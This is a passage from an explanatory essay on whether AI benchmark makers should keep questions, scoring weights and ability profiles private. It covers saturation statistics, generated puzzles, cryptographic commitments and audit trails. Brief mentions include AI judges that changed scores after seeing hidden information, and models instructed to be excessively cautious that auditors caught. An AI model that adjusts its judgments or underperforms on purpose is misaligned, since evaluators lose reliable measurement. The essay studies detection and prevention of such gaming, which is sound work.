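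Even so, AISI publishes some of its work. In June 2026 it released part of the software behind its evaluations and a new benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. Two of its researchers also co-wrote the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which breaks down eight safety benchmarks. AISI appears to be most secretive about its tests of dangerous abilities and more open about its tools and about benchmarks that are already public.

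### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues recommend a compromise between these policies, in which evaluators publish a benchmark's design but keep its content private and replace it regularly. The SAT and NIST's face recognition tests already work roughly like this. The proposal protects the questions from memorisation while letting outsiders judge whether the test is sensible.

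Evaluators could cite Truong and colleagues' paper to support either publishing or withholding an ability profile. The paper says a test's design should be public, so evaluators should publish the profile if it counts as part of the design. But a profile also estimates how much each ability contributes to the score, and the paper treats the method of combining item scores as content to hide. It criticises Chatbot Arena's fixed, public scoring formula because companies can optimise for it, and concludes that private content must include "aggregation rules and reporting protocols". Yet it also says that the public design should explain how evaluators derive the scores.

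The distinction between content and design works best for facts that clearly belong on one side. A question's wording helps someone who wants to memorise it but is of little use to customers judging the test. The same information in a profile helps both groups. If a profile shows that the contract-law benchmark depends 80% on recall, customers learn not to trust it for difficult interpretation, and developers learn to train for recall.

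The maker's best choice depends on whether the profile matches the stated design. If it does, publishing it directs developers toward abilities that users want, and the earlier example with two sets of weights suggests that this can make models better. If the profile contradicts the design, the maker could correct the benchmark before publishing the details. But it would have to warn customers in the meantime, because a public design document without the unfavourable profile would mislead them about the test. A short notice that the scores depend heavily on recall would give customers most of the warning they need, but it would also give developers most of the information they could use to game the benchmark.

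The maker could publish a less precise profile, for example that recall accounts for 40% to 60% of the score. This would be enough for most customers and would make it harder for developers to calculate the best training plan. It might not reduce gaming much, since a developer mainly needs to know which abilities matter. The maker also cannot keep the test's make-up completely secret if it publishes the scores of many models, because anyone can use factor analysis to work out a rough profile from them.

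### Does privacy keep a benchmark useful for longer?

Keeping a benchmark private may not delay saturation, the point at which it can no longer reliably separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 public language model benchmarks with four private ones and found no meaningful difference in saturation.

They measured saturation by comparing the best score with the fifth best:

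R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the expected error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high or very high saturation.

The results depend on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the error. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%. Their method calculates the error as if there were 32 questions, which gives a saturation index of 0.94, or very high. With all 1,000 questions, the index would be 0.13, or low. When they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with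 a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

A simpler weakness of the comparison between public and private benchmarks is that it includes only four private ones. Suppose 50% of public benchmarks saturate and privacy cuts the rate to 25%. There would still be a 26% chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, which would look like no effect. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding test data does not appear to prevent saturation, and advise benchmark makers not to rely on it alone. The advice is sensible, but their data cannot rule out a large benefit from privacy.

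Saturation is also different from gaming. A private benchmark can saturate because every leading model has mastered the task, while scores on a public one can stay spread out because some developers have gamed it more than others. The study found that a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Some of the link with the number of questions is automatic, because that number is part of the formula for the error. Older benchmarks were only slightly more saturated, and the trend was not statistically significant.

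The study still matters to whether evaluators should disclose profiles, because small advantages matter most when models have similar scores. If the top five models on a benchmark are within two points of each other, a gain of 1.7 points, like the one from matching training text to ten benchmarks, could move a model from fifth place to near the top. Such a gain would be less valuable if evaluators reported the margin of error, because readers could see that the order was uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting it, along with larger tests, regular updates and a rule set in advance for when to retire a benchmark.

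### Partial disclosure and what it protects

Evaluators have several ways to share only some information about a test. Most of these methods protect the questions or answers but do little to hide which abilities the test rewards.

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The current version of a test | Later versions that reward the same abilities |
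| Rotating or generated questions | Scores against memorised answers | The format and the mix of abilities |
| Answers kept on the evaluator's server | The answer key | The questions, if developers run their own models |
| Cryptographic commitments | Outsiders against later changes to the test | A test that was slanted from the start |
| Audit trails | Readers against undisclosed faults | Faults that the maker has listed but not fixed |

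#### Delay

Delay works only while other people cannot easily produce the same information. During the dispute over GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. A profile of a benchmark with public questions would be even easier to reproduce. The maker of a private benchmark could wait until it replaces the questions and then publish a profile of the old set, which critics could use to reassess past rankings. But if the new questions reward the same abilities in the same proportions, the old profile would still help developers raise their scores, so the maker would also have to change the mix.

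#### New questions

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) describes two ways of keeping questions fresh. The benchmark LiveBench publishes new questions from recent sources every month. *EnigmaForge* instead uses a program that generates a new puzzle for each starting number. The program creates a small logic problem and hides the clues in letters, receipts and logbooks. It then proves that the puzzle has exactly one solution and that removing any clue would allow more than one. The program is public, so anyone can inspect it, but evaluators can still test models on puzzles generated that day.

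Public generators give outsiders more control over the mix of abilities measured than a fixed test does. Eisner gave 25 models the same kinds of puzzle with and without a stated question, so in some versions the model had to work out what the problem was. Claude Opus 5.5 came second at recovering the facts across all versions, but 14th at finishing the task when it wasn't told the question. A maker could publish such results separately and let customers choose the ability they need.

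Eisner acknowledges that a laboratory could still train a model on many generated puzzles and overfit to their style. The score could then overstate how well the model handles real documents, even though the puzzles in the final test would be new, as they are for a developer who uses practice questions.

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious solution, benchmark questions that a model can answer but cannot learn from. They suggest exploiting differences between how current language models run and how developers train them. If this worked, benchmark makers could release their questions without fear of memorisation. The paper is a call to develop such methods, and even a perfect version would not stop a developer from writing new material that trains the same abilities.

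#### Hidden answers and verifiable scores

*DEP* (2026) describes a system that keeps the answers and scoring program on the evaluator's server. A developer runs its model, submits the outputs and gets back a score. This protects the answer key, but a developer that sees the questions can pay experts to answer them. If the developer instead hands over its model, the questions stay secret, but the company exposes its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation works only if both sides can keep their secrets, because evaluators who cannot protect their tests cannot fully guarantee their independence or results.

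Cryptography can help the two sides trust each other. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different code, and working backwards from the code to the file is impractical. A test-maker could publish the hash of a file containing its questions and weights before testing begins, then release the file a year later. Anyone could then recalculate the hash and confirm that the maker had changed nothing. If only a few weights were possible, outsiders could try them all until one matched, so the maker should add a long random number to the file before calculating the hash.

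In adversarial test design, critics often cannot tell whether a test-maker chose its scoring weights before or after seeing the scores. Publishing a dated hash of the weights would settle this for models released afterwards, but not for models already available, because the test-maker could have tested those privately before committing to the weights.

More advanced methods can prove that a score is correct while keeping some of the data behind it private. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove to another that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. A company could prove that a particular model scored 84% on the test with a particular hash without showing outsiders the model's weights or the questions. Eisner mentions a similar system, P⁴Bench, which keeps answers private but lets the public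 check the results.

Such a proof doesn't show whether the test is any good, and the zkSNARKs paper acknowledges that results on an unknown private benchmark mean nothing by themselves. An 84% score could come from a demanding exam in contract law or from 500 easy geography questions. For the proof to be useful, the evaluator has to disclose something about what the test measures, and an ability profile is one way to do this without releasing questions. Withholding the profile under this arrangement would remove much of the proof's value.

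Commitments can also keep the judges independent. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that independent verifiers use a blind "commit and reveal" procedure, recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. In such procedures, each verifier first publishes a hash of its result and reveals the result only later, so nobody can copy or adjust to the others' results. In the paper's pilot study, AI judges changed some of their scores after learning information that had been hidden from them.

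#### Audit trails

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, which requires no cryptography. It would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests impose, how the makers tried to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, he wants the operator to report a separate score for that part. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests.

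An ability profile would fit well in this audit trail, although Ganhotra does not mention one. A customer could then see that a score of 84% came from a test that had few known faults but relied heavily on recall. Developers would see this too, so an operator that publishes an audit trail has to be willing to fix the problems it reveals.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how published statistics can help auditors check individual models. An auditor can look for the suspicious answer patterns described earlier and, with records of a model's past ability, notice when the model suddenly behaves differently. Together, these two checks caught 94–97% of the models that the researchers had instructed to be excessively cautious. With an online service's earlier answers to the same questions, an auditor can also check whether the company has quietly replaced the model behind it. The researchers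 compared 16 such services with their earlier records and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

The same statistics can make a test easier to game if evaluators use them to shorten it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three sets of 25 questions could stand in for a collection of more than 5,000. If an evaluator published those 75 questions as its standard test, a developer could game it by training on less than 2% of the collection. Keeping the selection secret would not help much, because anyone with the published statistics could work out which questions were most informative. The evaluator could instead draw 25 questions at random for each test. When measuring the ability to refuse harmful requests, this would raise the typical error of the estimated score from 0.047 to 0.062, but developers would not know which questions to prepare for.
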